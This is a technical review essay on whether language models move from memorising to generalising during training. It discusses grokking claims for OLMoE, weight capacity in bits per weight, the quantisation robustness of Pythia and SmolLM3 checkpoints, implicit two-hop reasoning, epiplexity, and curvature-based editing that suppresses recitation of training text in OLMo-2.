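The grouping largely determines the shape of both curves. A training group contains only samples whose loss hardly changes after a certain checkpoint, so its loss curve must be flat from there on. A test group contains only questions that become reliably correct at a certain checkpoint, so its accuracy must jump there.

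Suppose a model never improves and has an even chance of getting each of 10,000 questions right at each of ten checkpoints. It will get about 312 questions wrong at the sixth checkpoint and right at the last four. Accuracy on just those questions is about 50 percent at the first five checkpoints, zero at the sixth and 100 percent afterwards. Selecting questions this way therefore produces a curve that looks like sudden learning even when the model has learned nothing.

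Sorting the questions this way produces a jump whether OLMoE improved suddenly or gradually, so the jump is not evidence of grokking. The length of the delay depends on how the groups are paired. All the groups in a domain cover the same subject, so the groups in one pairing may be only slightly more similar than those in another. Pairing the groups at random would show whether similarity is related to the delays.

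Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, object that the fine-tuning makes it unclear whether the observed changes come from pretraining alone. They also point out that Li and colleagues define grokking by training loss, without a matching set of held-out text.

### Low loss on text seen once

The word "memorised" is also doubtful here. Li and colleagues set the loss cut-off separately for each domain, so that 20 to 25 percent of the samples counted as memorised before the last checkpoint. In a check on the chemistry data, they tried cut-offs from 1.5 to 2.0. With natural logarithms, a loss of 2.0 means the model gives the correct next token a typical probability of about 14 percent. Its chance of reproducing a 20-token sentence would be less than one in 10^17. The small networks that grok, by contrast, get nearly every training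 answer right before they generalise.

Text can have a low loss because it is easy to predict. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the loss on a sample may settle before the model trains on it, and that earlier work might count this as generalisation. The delay they found may therefore be between two kinds of generalisation, where the model first predicts a type of text well and later answers exam questions about it.

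A large model could in principle memorise text in one pass. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) reports that larger transformers need fewer presentations to memorise a sequence, and that large ones can do it in one. Its models learned to memorise faster by training on random sequences. To show that OLMoE had memorised its training samples, we would have to compare its loss on them with its loss on similar text it never trained on.

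### Shared routes through the model

Li and colleagues also measured how OLMoE routes its training samples, and they interpret the changes as a move towards more efficient storage. For each sample, they listed the experts used most heavily in each layer. Their first measure is the number of edits needed to turn one sample's list into another's. For example, changing 3, 1, 5 into 3, 5 takes one deletion. The second is the smoothness of a single sample's route, based on how similar the chosen experts are in neighbouring layers.

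Early in pretraining, nearly all samples took the same route through the experts. The routes then diverged, and became more alike again after the loss on a group of samples had levelled off. Routes changed most in the early layers and became more varied in the last layer. Comparisons between routes for mathematics and code showed no steady trend, so samples were not all drifting towards the same experts. A much smaller model, with 55 million weights, showed the same pattern within one domain.

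Both measures correlated with benchmark accuracy at above 0.9 in absolute value, much more strongly and consistently than training loss did. But the values of the rank correlations suggest that each was calculated from only four to six checkpoints, and almost any two quantities that change steadily over so few points will be strongly correlated.

Shared routes don't show that the weights have become more compact. Two passages about chemistry can go through the same experts even if those experts store separate information about each passage. Routes were also nearly identical at the start of pretraining, when the model had learned very little. Similar routes take fewer bits to list, but that doesn't measure how much information the experts store.

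Li and colleagues prove a theorem that links simpler routing to lower test error. It covers a one-layer model with fixed routing and experts that train lazily, meaning their weights stay close to their starting values. In OLMoE, the routing changes during pretraining, and they found that the router's weights settle faster than the experts'. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect a link but doesn't explain the change they observed.

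### A delay in learning grammar

Muckatira and colleagues avoided fine-tuning by testing grammar, which they could measure from the probabilities a model gives to sentences. They trained models with 35 to 130 million weights on about 200 million tokens of web text. In a typical test, the model passes if it gives "Raymond is selling this sketch" a higher probability than "Raymond is selling this sketches".

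They then searched the training text for the key phrase of each pair, here "this sketch" or "this sketches", and counted the pair as exposed if either version appeared word for word. In five of the six kinds of grammar that met their selection criteria, the model generally reached 80 percent accuracy on exposed pairs 100 to 900 steps before it did on the rest. They also split the pairs at random 1,000 times into groups of the same sizes, and these random splits did not reproduce the lags.

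This is a better test than sorting questions by when they become correct, because exposure does not depend on the model's answers. But the random groups do not rule out an effect of word frequency. Phrases that occur in a limited amount of text tend to contain common words, and a model may learn the grammar of common words sooner whether or not it has seen the exact phrase. A phrase also counted as exposed if it appeared at any time in the 2,000 training steps, even after the model had started to answer correctly. The lag may therefore occur because familiar sentences are easier, even if the model never replaces memorised answers with a rule.

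The evidence on compactness is mixed too. Key phrases in the unexposed pairs took fewer bits to encode with the model's predictions, and most of this drop occurred during the lag. The drop shows that the model predicted the phrases better, but it doesn't measure how many bits the model's weights need. Muckatira and colleagues also took the difference between the model's internal signals for the correct and incorrect sentence in each pair. The effective rank of these differences rose after the model generalised, which means they spread over more directions.

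### Separating memorised bits from general knowledge

Morris and colleagues offer a way to tell whether a low loss comes from memorising. They compare the trained model with a reference model that stands for general knowledge of the data:

memorised bits = bits needed with the reference − bits needed with the better of the two models.

If a passage takes 200 bits to encode with the reference model and 150 with the trained model, the trained model has memorised 50 bits of it. The answer to an arithmetic problem may take almost no bits with the trained model, but it also takes almost none with a reference model that can do arithmetic, so little of the answer counts as memorised. Morris and colleagues treat the rest of the information a model holds about its data as generalisation.

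To measure capacity, they trained transformers on random sequences, which contain no patterns that could generalise. Each sequence had 64 tokens, each drawn from 2,048 possibilities, so a token carried 11 bits and a sequence carried 704. The models memorised small datasets completely, but on larger ones the total amount memorised levelled off. A model with 6.86 million weights stored about 25.1 million bits, equivalent to nearly 36,000 sequences.

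Across all the models, capacity was about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra bits did not hold extra data.

The figure depends on the network's design and training. The much lower figure of 0.785 bits per weight that Song and Ye used for their small transformers came from a version of the same method. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured small sets of added weights, which developers use to fine-tune a model without changing its original weights, and found 2.0 to 3.4 bits per added weight.

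Training time also affects how much a model stores. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, cite earlier work in which models stored about 2 bits per weight after seeing each fact 1,000 times, but only 1 bit after 100. They argue that short training and limited tuning have made capacity look smaller than it is. In their own experiments with up to 49,920 random facts, the width a transformer needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts.

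That result is compatible with a fixed number of bits per weight, because it concerns the model's width and not its total number of weights. The model also has a table with a row of weights for every name, and in these experiments the table grew with the dataset. If the number of names grows in proportion to the number of facts, N, both the information in the facts and the total number of weights grow roughly as N log N.

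Basareh and colleagues also trained transformers on facts that followed rules. In one dataset, for example, a relation between two names always held in both directions. The models could fit more of these facts than random ones. The researchers measured capacity only on the training facts, not on new questions, so the result supports the idea that a rule takes up less of a network than a list of facts.

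### Double descent

Morris and colleagues next replaced the random sequences with web text. As the training set grew, the models memorised more until the data filled their capacity. After that, measured memorisation and test loss both fell, a pattern the researchers identify as double descent.

Double descent usually appears when researchers keep the data fixed and enlarge the model, as Huang and colleagues did. Test error peaks where the model is just large enough to fit every training example. A common explanation is that a model of this size has just enough flexibility to fit the data, including the noise, so its behaviour between the training examples can be erratic. A much larger model can fit the same data in many ways, and training can settle on a smoother fit.

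Morris and colleagues kept the model fixed and enlarged the dataset, so the model went from having spare capacity to having too little. Test loss was highest when the data roughly filled the model's capacity. Jeffares and van der Schaar note that double descent generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size, perhaps because common practices such as stopping training early remove it.

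Morris and colleagues use "grokking" for a change that appears as the dataset grows rather than over training time. Each point on their curve is a different model, so no single model has to switch from memorising to generalising to produce the curve.

In real pretraining, a model would pass this point very early. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could store about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits per token. If memorising a token took 3 bits, the model would reach its capacity after about 10 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of its training. Limited capacity could affect nearly everything such a model learns, but it wouldn't explain a jump late in training.

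The fall in memorised bits also depends partly on the reference model. In one comparison, the reference was a model that predicts text best overall, and it may be much larger than the model being tested. Suppose a passage takes 200 bits to encode with the reference and 230 with a small model that has never seen it. If training on the passage lowers the 230 to 205, the small model has learned 25 bits about it, but the measured memorisation is still zero because the reference predicts the passage better. Part of the measured fall may therefore come from the small model's weaker predictions.

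The test loss does not have this problem, and the models' recall of text is consistent with it. Given the first 32 tokens of a passage, models trained on the largest datasets could complete about as many unseen passages as training passages, so even an exact completion was not evidence of memorisation.

### Generalising without a shortage

Morris and colleagues suggest that the change happens because a model that can no longer store examples one by one has to share information between them, which leads to generalisation. They offer this as "one theory" and do not test it by looking inside the models.

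A neural network can learn rules without being short of capacity, as the small networks trained by Power and colleagues and by Song and Ye did. Limited capacity may push a language model towards shared patterns, but training can also favour such patterns when capacity is plentiful.

### Chaining two facts

The clearest example of grokking on a task like those language models perform is in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* by Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024). They trained transformers from scratch to combine two facts without writing down the intermediate step. For example, a model should be able to use "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964" to give the year Barack's wife was born.

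The artificial world had 2,000 entities and 40,000 single facts. The training data contained all the single facts and some of the two-step facts that follow from them. The network fitted its training data by about step 14,000, when its accuracy on new two-step facts was at most 9.2 percent. Its accuracy on those new facts came close to perfect only after about 50 times as many steps.

The delay depended on the ratio of two-step facts to single facts in the training data. At a ratio of 18, the network reached 96.7 percent accuracy on new combinations before it had finished fitting the training data. Enlarging the dataset at a constant ratio had no comparable effect, so Wang and colleagues argue that grokking depends on the distribution of the data rather than on a critical dataset size.

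The ratio also determines what share of all the two-step facts the network trains on. Each entity had 20 relations, so about 19 two-step facts were available for each single fact. A ratio of 7.2, as in the main run, covers about 38 percent of them, and a ratio of 18 covers about 95 percent. The result therefore resembles the finding in modular arithmetic that the delay shrinks as the network trains on a larger share of the full table.

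Wang and colleagues traced how the network found its answers. After grokking, its lower layers looked up the first fact and produced the middle entity, here Michelle. The upper layers then used a second copy of the facts to get from Michelle to 1964. Before grokking, the middle entity had little influence on the output, so the network probably went straight from the question to a stored answer.

The chained solution is more compact, measured by the number of facts stored. In the main run, a memorising network has to store the 40,000 single facts and about 274,000 two-step facts. The chained solution stores the single facts and at most 38,000 copies of them, about a quarter as many entries. Each entry picks one of 2,000 entities, which takes about 11 bits, so memorising takes about 3.4 million bits and chaining takes less than 0.9 million.

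This network also had ample space, since its layers had about 57 million weights, enough to store roughly 200 million bits at the capacity that Morris and colleagues measured. Wang and colleagues found that stronger weight decay sped up the change, which they attribute to efficiency, as Varma and colleagues do for modular addition. Their count of facts is a rough proxy for the size of each solution, and they did not measure how many bits the weights needed.

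### The limits of the second copy

Wang and colleagues kept 5 percent of the single facts out of all the two-step training examples. The network knew these facts but never learned to combine them with each other, even after two million training steps. The need for a second copy also explains this failure, because nothing in training had required the network to store copies of these facts in its upper layers.

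Networks did generalise to facts they had never used in combination when the task was to compare two entities, for example by age. The lower layers looked up both ages in parallel, so the network needed only one copy of each fact. This solution generalised further than the one for the chaining task, which stored many facts twice. The two tasks differ in other ways, but sharing weights between layers also helped on the chaining task.

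He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, studied chaining in transformers that share weights between layers. One network fitted its training questions by about step 100,000 but did not handle the held-out facts reliably until about step 1,000,000. When the researchers added two-step training questions that used those facts in both positions, the network learned to combine them within 300,000 steps. It found its answers by the same internal route, so the long delay had not led to a better method.

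They also produced what they call fake grokking by adding training questions that used the held-out facts only in the second step. Test accuracy again rose late, but the network did not produce the middle entity on the way to its answers. After fine-tuning on 2,000 new facts, the network could recall them but not combine them with old ones. A late rise in test accuracy therefore doesn't prove that a network has learned the intended rule.

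Even the networks that did produce the middle entity failed when they needed a new fact for the second step, although they could use one for the first step almost immediately. Similarly, *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) suggests that knowledge learned from single facts transfers poorly because the network has to be trained on it in matching queries.

Longer chains of reasoning are even harder to learn. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) found in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* that the training data needed grew exponentially as the number of reasoning steps rose from two to four. Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) found in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* that models trained on multi-step arithmetic problems without a fixed pattern tended to overfit one pattern and fail on others.

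### Trials on real facts

*Grokking in the Wild* (Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci, 2025) tried to produce grokking with questions based on Wikipedia. The original data contained only one two-step fact for every two single facts, and a network trained on this data alone never showed delayed generalisation. This fits the count of stored facts, because with so few two-step facts, listing them may take no more entries than making the copies needed for chaining.

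Abramov and colleagues therefore used a language model to generate more data. For questions about whether two places are in the same country, they increased the number of single facts from 120 to 1,000 and combined facts from 60 to 8,000. Accuracy on new combinations rose late in training to 96 percent, compared with 59 percent for the same kind of network without the added data. Since these are yes-or-no questions, 59 percent is not far above chance.

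On questions that chain facts, the network reached 93 percent accuracy on familiar kinds of combination but only 7 percent on new ones, and accuracy on the new ones did not rise late in training. Training on full paragraphs instead of short statements brought only modest gains. Grokking can occur with facts about the real world, but here it needed simplified statements and mostly generated data, and it occurred on the easier of the two tasks.

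Fine-tuning is closer than pretraining to the original grokking experiments because developers repeat data during it. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that, for a fixed number of training steps, many passes over a few long examples of written reasoning work better than fewer passes over more examples. The reason is unknown. The study recommends using accuracy on the training text to decide when to stop. That would be a poor guide if these models grokked, because training accuracy would level off long before most of the improvement on new problems.

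Repeating training data also has limits in practice. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) cites SmolLM2, a small language model whose progress levelled off early when its developers trained it for about ten passes over the same mathematical text. Networks that grok modular arithmetic often need hundreds or thousands of passes over their training data.

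## Do language models become more compressible as they learn?

A language model could move towards more compact solutions without the delay seen in grokking. Researchers have looked for such a change by compressing checkpoints from different stages of pretraining. In the models they have studied most closely, later checkpoints are harder to compress, whereas small networks become easier to compress when they grok. This difference may come partly from how developers train large models and partly from language models' continual training on new text.

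### Rounding the weights of Pythia models

Urdshals and colleagues tested Pythia, a family of language models whose developers published checkpoints from throughout pretraining. All the models trained on the same text in the same order. The team tested models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, using checkpoints between steps 2,000 and 90,000. They left out later checkpoints because the original training runs seemed to have become unstable.

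They measured compressibility by quantisation:

1. They chose a limit and moved every weight beyond it back to the limit.
2. They rounded each weight to the nearest of several evenly spaced levels between the negative and positive limits, always including zero.
3. They tried different limits and kept the one that gave the lowest loss.
4. They repeated this with different numbers of levels and recorded the critical number, the smallest that kept the rise in loss to 0.5 or less.

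For example, if the limit is 0.3 and the levels are 0.1 apart, a weight of 0.17 becomes 0.2 and a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.3. There are seven levels, so each weight takes just under three bits.

A rise of 0.5 in loss is large, because with natural logarithms it lowers the typical probability of the correct next token by about 40 percent. Urdshals and colleagues chose this tolerance because the loss curves bend sharply at about that point, and other tolerances gave similar results.

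The critical number of levels rose during training, so later checkpoints tolerated less rounding. The estimated LLC rose too, smoothly in all but the smallest models. Over a large range of checkpoints, a straight line relating the two accounted for about 98 percent of the variation (R² ≈ 0.98).

This close fit is less impressive than it sounds because the fits exclude some checkpoints. Both quantities also rise with training, so they would be correlated even if neither affected the other. The critical number follows much the same curve when plotted against the training step as against the LLC. A stronger test would compare models with different LLCs at the same training step.

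The theory also predicts a linear relation between the LLC and the number of bits per weight, which is the logarithm of the number of levels. Urdshals and colleagues describe their result as linear in bits in one place and linear in levels in another. The two would look alike over a short range. Either way, the line shows only a trend, because the estimated LLCs are far too low to be taken literally.

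Other ways of damaging the models mostly gave the same trend. When the researchers kept only the strongest patterns in some of the weight matrices, later checkpoints generally needed more patterns, although the number levelled off for the largest model. Later checkpoints also tolerated less random noise when the noise was proportional to each weight. The trend was less clear with noise of a fixed size, probably because the weights changed in size during training. Removing random attention heads gave results too uneven to compare with the LLC.

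Urdshals and colleagues start from the idea that a network uses a large share of its weights to memorise its data and a small share to store a general solution. The rising complexity might therefore mean that Pythia is memorising more, but it would also rise if the model were learning more general patterns, and the experiments do not distinguish between the two.

### More text or a lower learning rate

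Ouyang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs*, had already found that Pythia models become harder to quantise as they train. They took 20 checkpoints from each of six models, with 160 million to 12 billion weights, and rounded the weights to two, three or four bits. They used GPTQ, a common method that rounds the weights while trying to keep each layer's output the same. Their fitted formula is

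rise in loss ≈ 0.017 × D^0.525 / (N^0.226 × P^5.50),

where D is the number of training tokens, N is the number of weights (excluding those that encode tokens) and P is the number of bits per weight. Ten times as much text makes the damage about 3.4 times greater. A model with ten times as many weights suffers about 1.7 times less damage, and rounding to four bits instead of three reduces it almost fivefold.

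Ouyang and colleagues propose using this damage to judge how fully trained a model is. They argue that a model hardly affected by rounding has not yet made use of the precision of its weights and could learn more. Their explanation is that early in training the weights change a lot between checkpoints, so the model must tolerate large changes. Later the weights change only in the third or fourth decimal place, and rounding moves them much further than training does.

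But weights also change less when the learning rate is lower, and developers usually lower it during training. A later Pythia checkpoint has therefore trained on more text and has a lower learning rate. Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) argue in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* that the effect earlier work attributed to the amount of text comes mainly from the learning rate.

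Their clearest example is SmolLM3, a model with three billion weights whose developers kept the learning rate constant for about ten trillion tokens before lowering it. The damage from quantisation rose quickly at the start of training, stayed roughly level for trillions of tokens, then rose sharply when the learning rate fell. Later in training, a stage on longer texts reduced the damage, while a stage meant to teach reasoning greatly increased it.

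Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues then trained their own model with 160 million weights at a constant learning rate and lowered the rate at different points in separate branches of the run. The branches trained on roughly 10 to 100 billion tokens, but quantisation damaged them all about equally once the learning rate had fallen. The researchers also repeated an experiment from *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024), in which the damage had grown with the amount of training text. When they kept the learning rate constant and lowered it only at the end, the damage grew more slowly in a model with 70 million weights and did not grow in one with 160 million.

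The loss of SmolLM3 fell as the damage rose, which leaves another possibility. Perhaps a model is harder to round when it predicts text better, because it knows more. Two further experiments count against this as a full explanation:

- Models trained with a higher learning rate suffered less damage than others that had reached a similar loss before rounding.
- Averaging the weights of several checkpoints from a run with a constant learning rate gave a model that, after rounding to three bits, predicted text better than any of the models trained with a falling rate. Before rounding, it had been slightly worse than they were.

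The damage probably depends on the shape of the loss around the trained weights. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that the curvature of the loss rose abruptly when the learning rate fell, so the same small change in the weights raised the loss more. They suggest that the model had moved into a narrower region of low loss, but they do not prove that this caused the damage.

### What quantisation still measures

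A narrower region takes more bits to specify, so quantisation error still reflects compactness in the sense of how precisely the weights must be set. It is a much poorer guide to how much a model has learned, because two models that predict text equally well can tolerate different amounts of rounding if they were trained with different learning rates. Comparing checkpoints is therefore informative only if their learning rates are similar.

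The criticism probably also applies to the LLC results. Lau and colleagues found that training image classifiers with a higher learning rate gave them a lower LLC, so the falling learning rate may have raised both the LLC of the Pythia models and their sensitivity to rounding. Measuring the LLC throughout a long run with a constant learning rate would help to separate the effect of the learning rate from that of further training.

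The amount of text may still have some effect. In Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues' results, the damage rose early in training and crept up slightly afterwards, even at a constant learning rate. But their results remove much of the reason to read the Pythia curves as a record of accumulating information. SmolLM3 may also have kept learning while its curve was level, since it could have stored new information in weights that it had not yet used much.

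### Information per weight

Another approach estimates the information in a model from its training run, without considering the precision of its weights. In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) used the prequential regret, which is the number of extra bits needed to encode the training text with the model as it learns instead of with the finished model. This equals the area between the model's loss curve and its final loss.

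They applied this to Pythia checkpoints that were close to compute-optimal, meaning that they had the best balance of size and training text for the computing power used. This balance is about 20 tokens per weight. Their fit was

information ≈ 600,000 × N^0.5 bits,

with an uncertainty of 0.1 in the exponent. A model with 100 times as many weights would therefore hold ten times as much information in total, but only a tenth as much per weight. Because the amount of text grows in step with the number of weights, the information per token would also fall to a tenth.

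This matches what one would expect from the way loss usually falls. If a model of fixed size has a loss of roughly

final limit + B / D^β

after D tokens, then the area above its latest loss is B × β/(1 − β) × D^(1−β). With β at 0.37, doubling the amount of text adds about 55 percent to the estimated information. Total information grows, but each additional token contributes less.

The estimate is loose, however. For a model with a billion weights, the fit gives about 19 bits per weight, but the same models still work reasonably well when each weight is rounded to four bits. Finzi and colleagues expect their estimate to become the lower of the two only at about 20 to 30 billion weights, which is beyond the largest Pythia model.

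The estimate also can't detect the kind of fall that occurs in grokking, because it rises as long as the loss keeps falling. Suppose a model has trained on a trillion tokens and then learns a short rule that lowers its loss by 0.01 bits per token. The model can now encode the earlier text in 10 billion fewer bits, so the estimate rises by 10 billion bits, even if the rule takes only a few thousand bits to write down.

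Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, found a much shorter code. They train a student model on text that it generates itself:

1. The student generates many possible batches of text.
2. A selection rule picks one batch, using a teacher model that trains on real text, so that the chosen batches follow the teacher's probabilities.
3. The student trains on the chosen batch, and the code records only which one it was.

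Anyone with the same untrained student and the same random number generator can rebuild the trained student from this record. Recording a choice takes close to zero bits when the two models' predictions match, however unpredictable the text is. It takes more when they differ. For example, if the teacher gives a token a probability of one and the student gives it one in eight, recording that token takes about three bits.

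This code stores compute-optimal language models in about one bit per weight. Morris and colleagues measured a capacity of 3.6 bits per weight by filling models with random data, which suggests that compute-optimal models have capacity to spare. Many developers train their models on much more text than is compute-optimal, so the models people use may not have this spare capacity.

Qiu and colleagues also found that, among models with the same loss, the larger ones have shorter descriptions despite having more weights. This is some of the best evidence that language models can reach the same performance with more compact solutions. But it compares separate models, and a larger model may have a shorter description because it needs fewer examples to learn the same thing. Within one run, every training step adds another choice to the description, so it can only get longer.

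### Structure that makes a description longer

A longer description of a model can be a sign that it has learned more of what is useful. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) divide the information in data into structure that can be learned within a fixed amount of computing time and a remainder that looks random. From all the programs that can predict the data within that time, they choose the one that takes the fewest bits in total to record both the program and its prediction errors. The program's length, called the epiplexity, measures the learnable structure, and the errors make up the remainder.

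They illustrate this with cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each either 0 or 1. At every step, each cell changes according to its own value and those of its two neighbours. The researchers trained language models to predict what a row of 64 cells would look like after 48 steps:

| Update rule | Behaviour | Structure learned | Randomness left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 15 | Regular and repetitive | Little | Little |
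| Rule 30 | Unpredictable in practice | Little | A lot |
| Rule 54 | Moving patterns that collide | A lot | A medium amount |

All three rules are equally short, but only rule 54 gave the models much to learn. With limited computing time, a model can't compute all 48 steps, so it has to learn which patterns appear, how they move and what happens when they meet. This knowledge generalises to new rows, but it takes more bits than the update rule that produced the data.

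In a further experiment with rule 54, the researchers compared models that predicted the last row directly with models that could work through the rows in between. At first, as computing power increased, direct prediction worked better and the best program got longer. Above a certain amount of computing power, the step-by-step models did better and the length of the best program dropped abruptly, probably because these models had learned the short update rule and applied it repeatedly.

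The drop resembles grokking in that a short rule replaces something longer, but it appears across models with different computing budgets, not within a single model. The researchers consider such cases uncommon. For natural data and ordinary computing power, they expect more training to reveal more structure and so lengthen the description.

A chess experiment links longer descriptions to useful knowledge. Models learned more structure when each game in the training data gave the final position before the moves than when the moves came first, presumably because they had to work out how the position had arisen. After fine-tuning, the models trained with the position first were about as good at chess puzzles as the others, but clearly better at judging which side was ahead. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* does not treat a long description as a guarantee of generalisation, since a model can learn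 a lot of structure that is irrelevant to a particular task.

### Expanding and contracting signals

Some measurements show language models becoming simpler during pretraining, but they concern the signals inside a model, not its weights. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) ran about 10,000 texts through checkpoints from two model families, Pythia and OLMo. They recorded the signal for the last token of each text and calculated the effective rank of these signals, which is high if they spread evenly over many directions.

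The rank changed in three phases. It dropped sharply at the start, while the developers were still raising the learning rate, then grew two- to threefold, and finally contracted as some directions became dominant. In the largest OLMo run examined, the rank later began to expand and contract again. The loss fell almost steadily throughout.

The expansion and contraction look like a move from memorising to generalising. During the expansion, the models' predictions grew closer to those of a program that looks up the longest matching phrase in the training text and counts what came next, and the match peaked late in that phase. Accuracy on TriviaQA then rose steeply, mostly during the contraction. Li and colleagues describe this rise with the word "groks".

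The comparison with grokking is weak for two reasons. The matching phrases were at most four tokens long in 72 percent of cases, so the test measures knowledge of common short phrases rather than memorisation of particular passages. And TriviaQA tests recall of facts, so a late improvement on it is nearly the opposite of grokking, in which a network replaces stored answers with a rule.

The contraction may also have a simpler cause. Li and colleagues reproduced all three phases in a small mathematical model in which some tokens were much more common than others and the signals had fewer dimensions than there were tokens. The model learned the common tokens first, then fitted the rare ones into directions it was already using. The contraction disappeared when they made all tokens equally common or gave the signals enough dimensions.

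A model with a lower rank can still depend on its weaker directions. A Pythia model with a billion weights answered 84 percent of a set of science questions correctly. Its accuracy fell to 23 percent when the researchers kept only its ten strongest directions, but was 85 percent when they removed only those ten.

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, found a similar sequence with a different measure. They estimated how much a model's signals reveal about the text it has just read and about the text that comes next. In an OLMo model with seven billion weights, both amounts grew at first. The model then slowly discarded information about its input that did not help with prediction. Smaller models had difficulty doing this late in training. Across several model families, models that kept less unnecessary information tended to score better on benchmarks.

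Researchers have long disagreed about whether networks need such compression to generalise, and Conklin and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks generalised without it. Compressing the signals also differs from compressing the weights, since a model can discard most of the details of each sentence it reads while its weights hold more facts than before. In the larger Pythia models, Urdshals and colleagues saw no fall in the LLC to match the contraction of the signals.

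### Total bits and bits per regularity

These findings need not conflict with what happens in small networks. A network that groks modular addition has only one fixed table to learn, so once it has found the rule, removing the memorised answers makes the whole network more compact. A language model continues to encounter new words, facts and patterns, so its total information can rise even if it stores each regularity, such as a rule of grammar or a method of arithmetic, in fewer bits than before.

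The following numbers are invented to show how this could work. They describe one early checkpoint and three possible versions of a later one:

| Checkpoint | Regularities learned | Bits per regularity | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1,000 | 5,000 | 5 million |
| Late, with more compact storage | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 million |
| Late, with unchanged storage | 2,000 | 5,000 | 10 million |
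| Late, with less compact storage | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 million |

All three late checkpoints are twice as large as the early one, so researchers who could measure only the total could not tell whether the model had become five times more efficient at storing regularities or half as efficient as before. Isolated facts would make the comparison even harder because they would add to the total without being part of any regularity.

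The rising complexity of Pythia is therefore not evidence for or against the idea that language models store general knowledge compactly. A fall in total complexity would not answer the question either. A model could become easier to compress because it had forgotten some facts, or because its developers had raised the learning rate, without storing any rule more efficiently.

It is plausible that a language model stores more information in total as it learns, while storing each regularity more compactly. In language models, only the rise in total information has much support. The evidence that each regularity becomes more compact comes mainly from small networks, with some indirect support from the finding that larger models can reach the same loss with a shorter description. There is also no agreed way to count regularities. A model may use the same weights for several rules, and dividing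 its total bits among them would then be partly arbitrary.

A better test would follow one known rule through pretraining. Urdshals and colleagues point out that the result of compression depends on the data used to measure the loss. Researchers could therefore compress each checkpoint until it began to fail at addition, for example, and ignore damage to everything else. If later checkpoints added equally well but could be compressed much further, and were taken at similar learning rates, that would be evidence that the model had come to store addition more compactly. The test would work best if few of the weights used for addition were also used for other things, so it depends on how separately a language model stores its skills and its memorised text.

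## Are general skills and memorised text stored differently in a language model?

A trained language model can follow an argument, add numbers, recall facts and recite some passages of its training text word for word. If its general skills take up less of the model than the memorised material, researchers might be able to damage one and spare the other. They have tried this by removing selected parts of the weights, and by pruning or rounding most of the weights to see which abilities fail first. Reciting text and reasoning depend on partly different weights, but it is much less clear which takes fewer bits to store.

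### Sorting the weights by their effect on the average loss

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, edited a version of OLMo-2, a language model with seven billion weights and publicly available training text. They looked for parts of its weight matrices that hardly affect the loss on typical text:

1. They ran about 20 million tokens through the model. For each matrix, they recorded the incoming signals and the sensitivity of the loss to the outgoing ones.
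2. They found the main directions of both. Each pair of an incoming and an outgoing direction defines one component of the matrix.
3. They multiplied the strengths of the two directions to estimate the component's curvature, which measures how sharply the average loss bends upwards when that component changes.
4. They kept the components with the highest curvature until these made up 60 percent of the total, and removed the rest.

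For example, if the incoming directions have strengths of 9 and 1 and the outgoing ones 4 and 1, the four components have curvatures of 36, 9, 4 and 1. The largest makes up 72% of the total of 50, which is enough on its own, so the other three are removed. Merullo and colleagues did this to two matrices in each of three late layers.

The researchers tested the model on passages that it could recite. Given 64 tokens of a passage, it had to produce the next 48 exactly. The edit reduced its success rate from 99.9 percent to 3.4 percent. On famous quotations, which they had not used to choose the settings, the rate fell from 99.9 percent to 16.1 percent. The edit also lowered the typical probability of the correct next token in ordinary text by about 17 percent.

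Removing the weakest patterns in a few matrices, without using the loss, suppressed recitation in this model about as well as the curvature method did. But in a smaller model with one billion weights, it left 40 percent of the quotations intact, while the curvature method left 28 percent.

### Sharp for one passage, flat on average

The method seems to contradict earlier research that linked memorised examples to high curvature, but Merullo and colleagues measured average curvature over many texts. If a model has stored one passage exactly, a small change to the weights responsible can ruin its recall, so the loss on that passage rises steeply. Different passages depend on different directions, so a direction that matters for only one passage can have low average curvature.

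Suppose a model has memorised 1,000 passages, each with its own direction in weight space. Along each of these directions, the loss has a curvature of 100 for one passage and zero for the other 999, so the average curvature is 0.1. Another direction supports grammar and has a curvature of 5 for all 1,000 passages. A memorising direction therefore has 20 times the curvature of the grammar direction for its own passage, but the grammar direction has 50 times the curvature when averaged over all the passages.

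An experiment with image classifiers supports this explanation. Merullo and colleagues gave 10 percent of the training images random labels, which a network can only memorise. After they removed the low-curvature components, the network gave the random label for 3.5 percent of those images, down from 82 percent, and the correct label for 67 percent, up from 11. Its accuracy on new images rose from 67 to 72 percent. As in the modular addition network of Nanda and colleagues, the network had already learned a general solution, and removing memorised material improved its accuracy. Networks trained with stronger weight decay typically separated memorised material from the general solution more clearly.

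### Which abilities survive

The edited language model kept most of its ability to reason about text, but lost some facts and much of its arithmetic:

| Test | Before (%) | After (%) | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciting training passages | 99.9 | 3.4 | 3% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2 | 11.6 | 40% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 67.5 | 44.7 | 66% |
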